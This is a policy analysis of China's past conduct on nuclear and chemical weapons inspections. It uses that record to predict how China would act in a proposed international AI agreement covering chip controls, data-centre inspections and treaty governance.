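Specialists on Chinese thinking mostly describe a wish to protect China itself from scrutiny, and do not report hostility to verification as such. The American scholar Nancy Gallagher finds that Chinese experts broadly agree that arms control treaties need built-in verification. She adds, in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), that China may accept a measure as part of a binding treaty but reject the same measure as a stand-alone gesture of transparency. This is consistent with China letting OPCW inspectors into hundreds of chemical plants while refusing to publish the number of its warheads.

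The most common Chinese argument against intrusive inspection is that it harms the weaker side more, even when both sides have equal rights of access. In 2020 Tong Zhao put the American arsenal at about 3,800 active warheads and China's at perhaps fewer than 300. If inspectors from each country learned where the other kept its weapons, the United States could use the information to plan a first strike that would destroy nearly all of China's. China could do very little with the same information, because it has too few weapons to destroy thousands of American ones.

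Wu Riqiang, a nuclear strategist at Renmin University in Beijing, has argued that China's small nuclear force long deterred attack because no attacker could be certain of having found all of it. An effective inspection system would reduce that uncertainty and so weaken China's deterrent.

Zhao reports in the Carnegie Endowment's *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020) that many Chinese experts also have practical worries about verification. They doubt that it could catch cheating by the more technologically advanced side, and fear that it would enable espionage. More intrusive inspection would make cheating easier to catch but espionage harder to prevent. Zhao treats both worries as genuine and attributes much of the scepticism to inexperience, since China has hardly ever negotiated or carried out agreements of this kind with a rival. He suggests inviting Chinese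 experts to watch the mock inspections that train American inspectors, and advises the United States not to press for intrusive on-site inspection until such exchanges have built some confidence.

The fear of espionage has some historical basis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. This gave any country with military secrets a reason to care about who employs the inspectors and who sees their data. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors had been on loan from governments, while those of its successor, UNMOVIC, were UN employees. China still voted for unrestricted access to Iraq in 2002, so the affair did not turn it against inspection in general.

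Gallagher notes that China did not question the need for on-site inspections even in the test-ban talks, where it resisted the use of American intelligence. Li Bin, a leading arms control expert at Tsinghua University whose views Gallagher describes, says that Americans think of security in terms of threats, which they try to deter, while Chinese officials and experts think in terms of "challenges". These include falling behind in a technology that a more advanced country could then exploit, perhaps unintentionally. If so, China would worry about foreign inspectors with better instruments than its own, even if the inspectors were honest.

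Americans often explain Chinese reluctance by saying that China believes "transparency is a tool of the strong to be used against the weak". Gallagher, who cites this explanation, points out that the Chinese army publishes a good deal in Chinese that foreigners seldom read. The slogan is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese officials believe, although Chinese experts do worry about unequal power.

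*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is the broadest review of the subject. It uses public sources on China's mainstream thinking and practice. Meier and Staack take from it the phrase "China's traditional belief in the top-down approach of trust-building", which means that political leaders should establish trust first and technical measures can follow. Many Western specialists instead assume that inspectors are most useful between governments that do not trust each other. Meier and Staack hope that technical work could narrow this gap, and note that China observed an international partnership on verifying nuclear disarmament from 2014 to 2017, then stopped taking part.

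In *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that any group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament should work by consensus, respect "non-discrimination" and begin with the easier tasks. These conditions would let China block any method it disliked, but they don't rule out intrusive methods in a treaty it had helped to write.

The argument from weakness becomes less persuasive as China grows stronger. Zhao himself observed in 2020 that Chinese nuclear forces were becoming more mobile and varied, so their survival depended less on hiding their exact number, and he thought China could safely reveal the overall size of its arsenal. In a 2020 report from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov accepts that inferiority could once have justified China's secrecy but thinks it now looks threatening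 to China's neighbours. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* is more sympathetic, arguing that an end to the secrecy could mean China was moving away from a defensive nuclear posture, because a country planning to survive an attack hides its weapons, while one that wants to intimidate others gains more from displaying them.

Another problem with the argument from weakness is that China has applied it consistently only to itself. If inspection harms the weaker side more, it must have harmed Iraq more than it could ever harm China, yet China did not defend Iraq on these grounds in 1991. It came closest to making the argument for another country when it joined Iran and Russia in saying that inspectors could not return to Iran's bombed sites while the threat of attack remained.

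### Is China being hypocritical?

China's best reply to that charge is that the NPT treats nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states differently. Meier and Staack point out that the recognised nuclear-weapon states have no obligation to open even their civilian nuclear plants to inspection. A government can ask others to keep a promise it never made without contradicting itself, even if its privilege is unfair.

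The reply addresses only China's obligations, not what it could accept voluntarily. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have the same privilege but still allow some inspection visits of the kind that China left out of its Additional Protocol. But Meier and Staack call the limited access that China, Russia and the United States give the IAEA "symbolic at best".

China's history with the NPT also makes the reply awkward. For decades it criticised the treaty as discriminatory, a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop China and others from fully developing nuclear arsenals. It first attended an NPT review conference in 1990 and joined the treaty in 1992, with the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state. Meier and Staack find that it still alternates between speaking for developing countries and defending its rights as a nuclear-weapon state.

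At the NPT review conference in August 2022, China raised its concerns about the Australian submarines, opposed stronger commitments on nuclear transparency, and successfully resisted a call to halt production of material for weapons. But according to the conference's president, Gustavo Zlauvinen, China "let go" of its objection to wording on transparency and reporting the day before the conference ended, to make a final document possible. Russia then blocked the document.

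The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fairer test of double standards, because it gives every member the same duties. Meier and Staack report that routine inspections in China run without major problems. That suggests China can tolerate equal rules, though it accepted these for weapons it had already decided to give up.

### How far to trust the test

The eight cases are a small sample and are not independent. China and Russia voted the same way on Syria's reactor, on most of the resolutions about Iraq and on every recent one about Iran. A single decision by China to work more closely with Russia could explain several of the later cases in the table.

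Most of the votes also covered more than access. A resolution on Iran or Syria typically combines a demand for access with blame and a threat of consequences, and a government can vote only on the whole text. China may have supported the demand for access and objected to the rest. Its explanations after a vote help somewhat, but governments write them with an audience in mind, and there is no public record of how Chinese officials weighed the matter in private.

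China risked little in many of the votes because everyone knew the result beforehand. The Syrian referral would have passed whether China voted no or abstained. China risked only slightly more by voting for unrestricted access to Iraq, since the other fourteen members were voting the same way. It committed more through some of its later actions, such as sending a ship to help with Syria's chemical weapons, but there is much less evidence of this kind.

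Consent is also difficult to measure. Iraq agreed to inspection after losing a war, Syria under threat of missile strikes, and Iran under heavy sanctions. Counting all of these as consent makes the consent explanation almost impossible to disprove, while counting none of them means China has supported coercion much more often than its diplomats would admit.

Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that every Council or Board vote in which China demanded access from an unwilling government took place in 2017 or earlier, and most were before 2013. China then had a smaller nuclear arsenal, a less hostile relationship with the United States, and a larger role in writing the resolutions. All three have changed, and no later case shows which mattered most.

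## What would an AI agreement aimed at third countries ask of China?

Under the most detailed proposal, China would run a worldwide inspection system jointly with the United States, refuse AI chips to countries that stay outside it, and accept in advance that another member might bomb a data centre abroad. Other proposals leave China out and treat it as one of the countries to restrain. No government has adopted any of them. In their 2026 talks, China and the United States have so far agreed to exchange views on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

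### Why restrain countries that are not in the lead?

Third countries are those that an agreement is meant to restrain but that did not write it. The usual argument for including them is that they would soon catch up if only the leaders held back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

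Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation each year. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and the draft cites evidence that the FLOP needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 3⁵, or 243, times less in five years. Many more countries could train a model with that amount, about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

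Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, gives a more commercial reason. Countries that regulate their own AI companies will not want another country to become a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, where developers can escape the rules (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

A government that doubts the danger could see this as a cartel of leading powers keeping a valuable technology to themselves. Belfield concedes that critics could call his plan unfair for the same reasons as the NPT, which China long condemned as discriminatory. The draft treaty is less open to that charge because China and the United States would have to stop too, but they would still write the rules and supply the inspectors.

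### What inspectors would look at

Inspectors could start with the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, counting them, recording their serial numbers and following them from factory to user. Very few companies make the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that the sensitive goods on nuclear export lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

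The chips sit in data centres, and large data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing. Training creates or changes a model, while inference only runs an existing one, and most proposals restrict large training runs. The last target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and a developer can publish them, and nobody can recall them once they are public. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep weights inside one closely monitored data centre.

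Studies of verification largely agree that physical inspection could work soon. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but says it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

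Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods that could each provide separate evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Cheats could probably get round the first three until engineers make substantial progress. The last three need little preparation, although a determined government might defeat them by using loyal staff.

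The verification methods available now are therefore mostly intrusive. Automated checks might one day confirm what a chip is doing without revealing a company's code or an army's secrets, but until they are ready, inspectors have to go on site. This is awkward for any country that wants to verify others while protecting its own secrets.

Even good automated monitoring of how chips are used works only on chips the inspectors know about, and cannot rule out training in a secret data centre, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. In a third country that refuses to declare its chips, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, intelligence and informers.

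Inspection could begin with export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses checks that the United States could make on chips it has sold abroad, and suggests that these could later support international agreements. One is a random return request, which requires the buyer to send back particular chips at short notice to show that it still has them. Another is video inspection, which is intrusive mainly during setup. Both would test inspection in third countries before any treaty existed, although they would be enforcing American law.

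### A treaty with two founders

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Some existing models used more than that, including DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This threshold is meant to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

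An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with China and the United States as its only initial members. The Council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical staff. The two could admit other members later. Other countries would sign up to rules they could not amend or block.

The two founders would also do much of the inspecting. A medium-sized training run could not start in any member country until inspectors representing China and the United States were present and had approved it in writing, and either could refuse. The two governments would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This would give Chinese officials a say over laboratories in France or India, and would subject laboratories in Shanghai to the same oversight by American officials. Once the necessary automation existed, sensitive sites such as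 military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners.

If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser would both have to approve the inspectors, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

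However, the inspection would need the consent of both China and the United States. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the executive council. Under the AI draft, either country could stop an inspection alone, whether the suspect site was in its own territory or a friendly country's. To compensate, the draft would let the two countries run separate verification efforts with their own intelligence services.

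### Terms for countries that stay out

A country that didn't join would have no duty to admit inspectors. The draft relies instead on denying it the means to build advanced AI, and then on punishment:

- Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips.
- They could spy on its AI work, and the treaty would encourage them to help one another do so.
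- If it appeared to be developing superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres.

A member that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterward.

Under the draft, a single member could use force without the Council's prior approval, though the Council would review the action. Other members would promise not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's conditions. China could therefore veto sending inspectors to a third country but not an American air strike on it. The paper cites as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, both of which China opposed.

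Two other provisions would be difficult for China. Selling chip-making equipment, even to another member, would require the Council's consensus, so the United States could keep blocking sales to China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not sign as a state but would accept inspection through a separate arrangement. This would be modeled on the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear plants, which take place by agreement with Taiwan and the United States. China claims Taiwan as its territory and might not want Washington to have the same role in AI inspections.

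Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages that begin with transparency measures. Their technical case is also out of date. They focused on training because it seemed that running the models of August 2025 (inference) could not speed up AI research much. Models now do far more of that research, and Scher and colleagues warned that controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

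### An "IAEA for AI" without China

Belfield proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. This follows the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards. The agency would start with shared testing and remote monitoring. It would introduce data centre inspections last, and only for the largest centres.

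Belfield sees an advantage in including every country that develops frontier AI, since none could then undercut the others on safety. But he thinks a body of US allies without China is more likely, because of general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to American chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. The chip agreement would need only a few countries, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in production. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them would soon fall behind.

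In this version, China would itself be a third country. Belfield argues that it would still be better off than under the current controls, because it could regain access to chips by proving it met the agency's standards. But China would have to accept inspection under rules written by its rivals, a position close to that of a non-nuclear-weapon state that joined the NPT late.

China could also weaken such an agreement from outside by selling its own chips to countries that the members had cut off. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments put an independent Chinese supply chain years or decades away. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China was already producing some notable AI chips.

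In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a more equal arrangement, in which two rival blocs jointly guarantee the equipment. Each AI chip would carry two security processors, one designed by each bloc, and would lock if their outputs disagreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would be of little use without a matching flaw in the other. Third countries could trust the system as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding against them.

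Factories would need inspection too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

### Five jobs for China

The table compares what China would have to do as a founder and as an outsider.

| Task | As a founder, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | As an outsider to the agency that Belfield expects |
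|---|---|---|
| Agreeing rules | Set them with the United States, each with a veto | Accept or reject rules that others wrote |
| Limiting supply | Deny chips and chip-making machines to non-members, and stop training large models | Decide whether to sell to countries that members have cut off |
| Backing access | Approve each challenge inspection and send inspectors abroad | No formal role, but could encourage or discourage other countries from admitting inspectors |
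| Judging breaches | Agree with the United States that a country has broken the rules | Accept or dispute the agency's findings |
| Imposing penalties | Apply sanctions and tolerate lawful attacks by other members | Decide whether to respect the members' export bans |

Limiting supply would probably be the largest day-to-day burden on China. The limits would cover models as well as chips, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights lets every third country download a copy, and it cannot impose conditions later.

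Technical studies cannot show whether China would accept these jobs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an AI agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, but it examines only the mechanisms and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

### What China says about governing AI

The AI section of China's 2025 white paper on arms control covers only military uses. In it, the State Council Information Office calls for human control of weapons and an international framework open to all countries. The section does not mention inspection, in China or elsewhere. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, finds that the white paper's treatment of new technologies generally lacks ways to monitor compliance or respond to violations.

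China is clearer about who should make the rules. It wants the UN to play the central role and developing countries to have a bigger voice. It says that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones, "still less serve as an excuse for sanctioning and suppressing other nations". This objection applies directly to Belfield's allied agency. A treaty run by China and the United States alone would also be hard to reconcile with China's call for universal rules, although China would have less reason to object to a bloc it helped to lead.

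Two other positions in the white paper are also obstacles. China says every country has the right to develop and use AI for peaceful purposes, and it opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". A ban on selling chips to non-members would be such a barrier. China also holds that each state has jurisdiction over the information infrastructure and data on its territory, which would include data centres. A host government could still consent to inspection, but it could easily cite this principle to refuse.

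In other, more encouraging passages, China says it takes measures to limit the proliferation risks of military AI. When it exports arms, it requires the buyer's government to certify who will use them and to promise not to pass them on without China's permission. China could adapt those conditions to AI chips, but someone would still have to check that buyers complied.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also called for a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in the city. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, not as an inspectorate. It would suit China's preference for a forum open to everyone, but it is very different from a two-country council with the power to search data centres.

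Of the proposed verification methods, China has reacted most sharply to location tracking. One version sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the computer that sent the question. At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American politicians for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The dispute was about American technology tracking chips inside China, so it does not show whether China would object to a jointly run system that tracked chips in other countries.

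### The talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Any serious plan to restrain third countries would have to bring export controls back into the talks.

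The two governments announced the results of the visit in almost the same words. They agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due by November, and to open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments reached no formal AI agreement.

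*'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. This was the closest Xi came to the subject of other countries. He could have meant stopping criminals, restraining other governments or both. A channel for reporting incidents would be useful in any of these cases, but a government can report an incident without letting anyone inspect the cause.

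## How would China probably act in such an AI agreement?

China would probably help write the rules and support inspections in countries that had already agreed to them. It would be much less dependable once inspectors accused one of its partners. Its support for inspection abroad is weak evidence of whether it would open its own data centres to inspectors. All of this is inferred from nuclear inspections, not AI, and some of it rests on votes more than a decade old.

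### What the nuclear record suggests for each task

Writing rules is the task China is most likely to take on. It helped negotiate the main Iran texts between 2006 and 2015, drafted a verification protocol for North Korea in 2008 and co-wrote the 2016 cargo rules, and it usually votes for what it has helped to write. It also gains status this way. Meier and Staack note that the Iran and North Korea talks put China on an equal footing with other major powers, and a treaty led by two countries would raise its standing further. But the choice of forum could cause trouble. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, finds that Chinese and American policy statements disagree about the UN's role in setting and overseeing AI rules. China would probably want the UN to endorse whatever the two governments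 agreed, as the Security Council endorsed the Iran deal.

China would probably control its official trade with a banned country but tolerate some smuggling, as it did with North Korea. Large Chinese chipmakers would probably stop selling to that country because their accounts would reveal the sales. Small traders might continue, and a box of chips is much easier to hide than a shipload of coal.

China would also lose little at first from a ban on chip sales. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts China's output of AI computing power this year at only about 2 per cent of that of American companies. China would lose more as its industry grew. The nuclear record is almost no guide to controls on AI models, because customs officers have never had to stop the spread of files that anyone can download.

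China's support for access would depend on what the host country has already signed. The 2015 Iran deal is good evidence that China will support very intrusive inspection of a country that has consented to it. The evidence that China would support inspecting an unwilling country is much weaker, since it last voted to demand access from one in 2017.

China has been least dependable when judging breaches. It voted against the findings on Iran and Syria, and against letting chemical weapons inspectors name attackers. In the Iranian case, it mostly criticized the timing and politics of the resolutions, not the inspectors' measurements. An AI inspectorate that only published facts might therefore meet less Chinese resistance than a council that had to vote on whether a country had broken the agreement. The prediction that China would oppose a finding against a partner is fairly strong because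 it is based on recent and repeated votes.

China voted for UN sanctions on both Iran and North Korea, usually after weakening them, and has vetoed new measures since 2022. In an AI agreement, it would probably help write a list of penalties and then resist using them against a partner. China also opposed the military strikes on Iraq and Iran, so it would almost certainly try to delete the clause in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that lets one member attack a data centre in another country.

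### Would China let inspectors in at home?

China's support for inspecting Iran and North Korea does not show that it would accept inspection itself. Under the NPT, China could ask Iran to admit inspectors without admitting more of them itself. It could not do the same under the draft treaty, because American inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in Shanghai before the runs could start.

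The evidence for this question has to come from how China has handled inspections of its own sites. China has let chemical weapons inspectors into its commercial factories hundreds of times, so it might accept similar visits to ordinary commercial data centres. It has never opened its nuclear weapons sites to inspectors, and would very probably refuse to open military data centres. The laboratories that build its strongest AI models are harder to classify, because they are commercial but the government may see them as strategic assets. China has refused access to civilian laboratories before, when it rejected a 2021 audit in Wuhan whose findings might have been damaging.

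China would insist on equal treatment as a minimum. Meier and Staack judge that China is not ready to accept constraints on its arms policy unless the United States accepts similar ones. Equal rules might still not be enough, because Chinese experts worry that inspection harms the weaker side more. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University, Sun says that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. Sun still sees a strong incentive for both countries to explore cooperation.

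### A hidden data centre: an illustration

In a hypothetical case, a country has joined an agreement with the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. Its electricity use and a whistleblower's report suggest that it is hiding 10,000 H100 chips in a building in an industrial park. The government says the building is a warehouse and refuses a visit.

Delays matter more here than in most nuclear disputes. By the draft treaty's assumptions, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so they would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. If the country could keep inspectors out for 24 days, as Iran could under the 2015 deal, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure Belfield gives for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Uranium particles can stay in a building for years, but a finished training run may leave little behind except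 a file that someone can copy and take elsewhere.

The table shows the likely result under three ways of deciding whether to inspect.

| Who decides | The host is China's partner | The host is a US ally |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, by consensus | Delay, then probably deadlock | China presses for access, and the United States can block it |
| A majority of members, with no veto | Members order access over China's objection | China votes for access, and the result depends on other US allies |
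| The UN Security Council | Deadlock after a Chinese veto | Possible deadlock after an American veto |

If inspections required consensus and the host were a partner of China, China would probably call for talks and withhold its consent until the host agreed. It responded in much the same way to the request for access to two Iranian sites in June 2020. Quiet persuasion might work, since Iran opened both sites within about three months. But in that time, the hidden chips could complete more than 70 training runs at the banned level.

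The IAEA's Board has passed nine resolutions on Iran over China's objection since 2020, and China has stayed on the Board and kept contributing money to the agency's work in Iran. An AI agreement could therefore let a majority vote order access without driving China out, though a country could still refuse inspectors, as Iran continues to do. China might also reject a majority rule that applied to its own sites. The one it accepted in 2015 covered only Iran, and it would probably again want majority votes on inspections of third countries and a veto over inspections of its own sites.

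The Security Council route works only when no permanent member protects the host country, as with Iraq in 1991. After the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, *Arms Control Today* judged that the Council was unlikely to act because of Russian and Chinese opposition. Even when China cooperated in 2006, almost six months passed between the Board's referral of Iran and the Council's first binding demand.

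The predictions of how China would act toward one of its partners are based on many of its votes. The predictions for a US ally are based mainly on the case of Australia's nuclear-powered submarines, where China has asked for stricter terms. China's record also can't show whether the United States would shield its ally.

### Where the comparison breaks down

No AI treaty offers China anything like its privileged status under the NPT. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make China a founder with a veto, but its laboratories would have to keep within the same limits as everyone else's. China might therefore be more cautious about writing intrusive rules that would also bind it. It might instead demand privileged status, which countries such as India and Brazil would have little reason to accept.

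China's commercial position would also be different. It stopped being Iran's main nuclear partner in 1997, years before inspectors began uncovering Iran's secret work. In AI, inspectors might find Chinese chips running a Chinese model in a hidden data centre. That possibility would give China a reason to keep them out, particularly if a Chinese company had broken the rules. But Chinese sellers would know who had bought the chips, and China already reports its nuclear exports to the IAEA under its Additional Protocol, so a duty to report chip exports would resemble one it has already accepted.

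Most data centres are civilian, which looks encouraging because civilian industry is where China has accepted the most inspection. But a fertiliser plant needs time and new equipment to make nerve agent, whereas a data centre's operator can switch its chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model by changing the software. Inspectors might therefore have to stay on site or monitor the chips continuously, which is more than China has had to accept at its chemical factories. They would also be close to code and model weights that a company could lose in a single theft.

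The attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites could make inspection harder everywhere. Iran's foreign ministry has blamed its refusal of access on these "aggressive actions", Xinhua reports. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to *Arms Control Today*. A third country with a large data centre could conclude that an enemy might use the chip locations it gives inspectors to plan an attack.

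That fear has some basis, because the draft treaty requires countries to gather their larger chip clusters in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues explain that this makes the chips easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A country that hides its chips may be no safer, because intelligence services can probably find large data centres anyway and hiding them makes the country look guilty. Still, China has endorsed Iran's argument that inspections cannot return to normal under the threat of attack, and it could easily make the same argument for a partner with a data centre.

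### The cases for hope and for doubt

China has supported the most intrusive inspections when it feared that the alternative was war, and dangerous AI could threaten China more directly than an Iranian bomb would. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could lead to quick cooperation, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some Chinese officials already talk about the danger. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of such statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as warning in 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. Ding said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" within the framework of the UN.

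Scholars from China and the West have also begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. They examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked through oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure itself. This is more useful than a general call for safety, but the paper does not commit either government, and it says practical arrangements need more research and testing. Ding's speech is even weaker evidence, because he did not propose inspectors.

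McGuire, who led work on US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks China is very unlikely to accept limits that would stop it catching up. He also thinks that nobody could verify such limits and that China would probably break them. He says that the United States sent technical experts to the two governments' only AI safety dialogue of that period, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also says that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

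R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* reaches a similar conclusion from the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while others complied. The American think tank therefore favours dialogue but opposes formal limits where cheating is hard to detect.

Both arguments apply more strongly to limits on China than to inspection of third countries. McGuire accepts that the two governments share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and restraining other countries would not stop China from catching up. The biological convention has no inspectors, so its failure shows the danger of unverified promises and is not evidence against verification. A large data centre is also easier to find than a biological laboratory.

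McGuire proposes tightening export controls until China sees a reason to negotiate seriously. The nuclear record offers mixed evidence that such pressure would work. American threats may have helped persuade China to enforce sanctions on North Korea in 2017. But China stopped supporting pressure on Iran as relations between China and the United States worsened, and tighter controls would worsen them further.

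Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings between technical experts. It reports a suggestion by the industry analyst Paul Triolo that the two governments could agree on red lines, including for the use of AI by third parties, but says this is more than the next phase of talks can reasonably deliver. China's nuclear record supports starting with expert meetings, because China has worked with the IAEA on inspection technology while refusing access to anything secret.

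### What should the drafters of an agreement do?

Countries that want an AI agreement should draft it with China. China may have opposed the recent Iran resolutions as much because its relations with Washington were worsening as because it had no part in drafting them, but including it would still remove one of its reasons to object.

An AI agreement should settle as many of the inspection rules as possible before anyone is under suspicion. In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, China accepted a 24-day timetable for access and a vote it could lose, before it knew what inspectors would find. An AI agreement would need a much shorter timetable. The 24 hours in the draft treaty would be short enough, but they begin only when China and the United States have both approved the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. A better default is the one China has already accepted in the Chemical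 Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

A technical body should determine the facts. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical staff can tighten some limits for 30 days before the Executive Council has to approve the change. Drafters could extend this power to urgent inspections, so that an inspection could begin before a veto could stop it. Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Members would then not have to prove what any hidden chips were doing, and China would have less room to dispute the evidence.

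Third countries will also want some protection from attack. The agreement could forbid members from striking a declared data centre as long as inspectors have full access to it. China would probably support this, since it has called for "credible assurances" for Iran. However, the United States might refuse to give up the option of force. The promise would also be worth little if members broke it once.

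Snapback is the obvious objection to all this advice. It had fixed deadlines and penalties agreed in advance, and China still rejected the result.

Snapback settled whether UN sanctions on Iran were restored, because the UN Secretary-General and most members of the Security Council treated them as restored despite China's protests. It did not ensure that they were enforced, which depended on Chinese ports, banks and customs officers. Clearer drafting would help a little. China disputed who could start the procedure and whether they had followed every stage, so an AI agreement could name an official to certify both, though a government that wants to protect a partner can usually find another argument.

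Penalties that work without China's help would be more reliable. The few countries that control advanced chip production could stop supplying chips to a country that refused inspectors. This would be effective while China produces few chips of its own, but less so later. Scher and colleagues also mention chips with built-in locks that would disable them unless several governments kept renewing their approval. One of those governments could then enforce a penalty by withholding its approval, without relying on Chinese customs officers.

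A single hostile government could abuse such locks to shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but if China's approval were required, it would regain its veto. China's suspicion of tracking features in Nvidia's H20 suggests it would refuse foreign locks on chips in its own data centres. It might accept them on chips sold to third countries, where its own approval would be one of those required.
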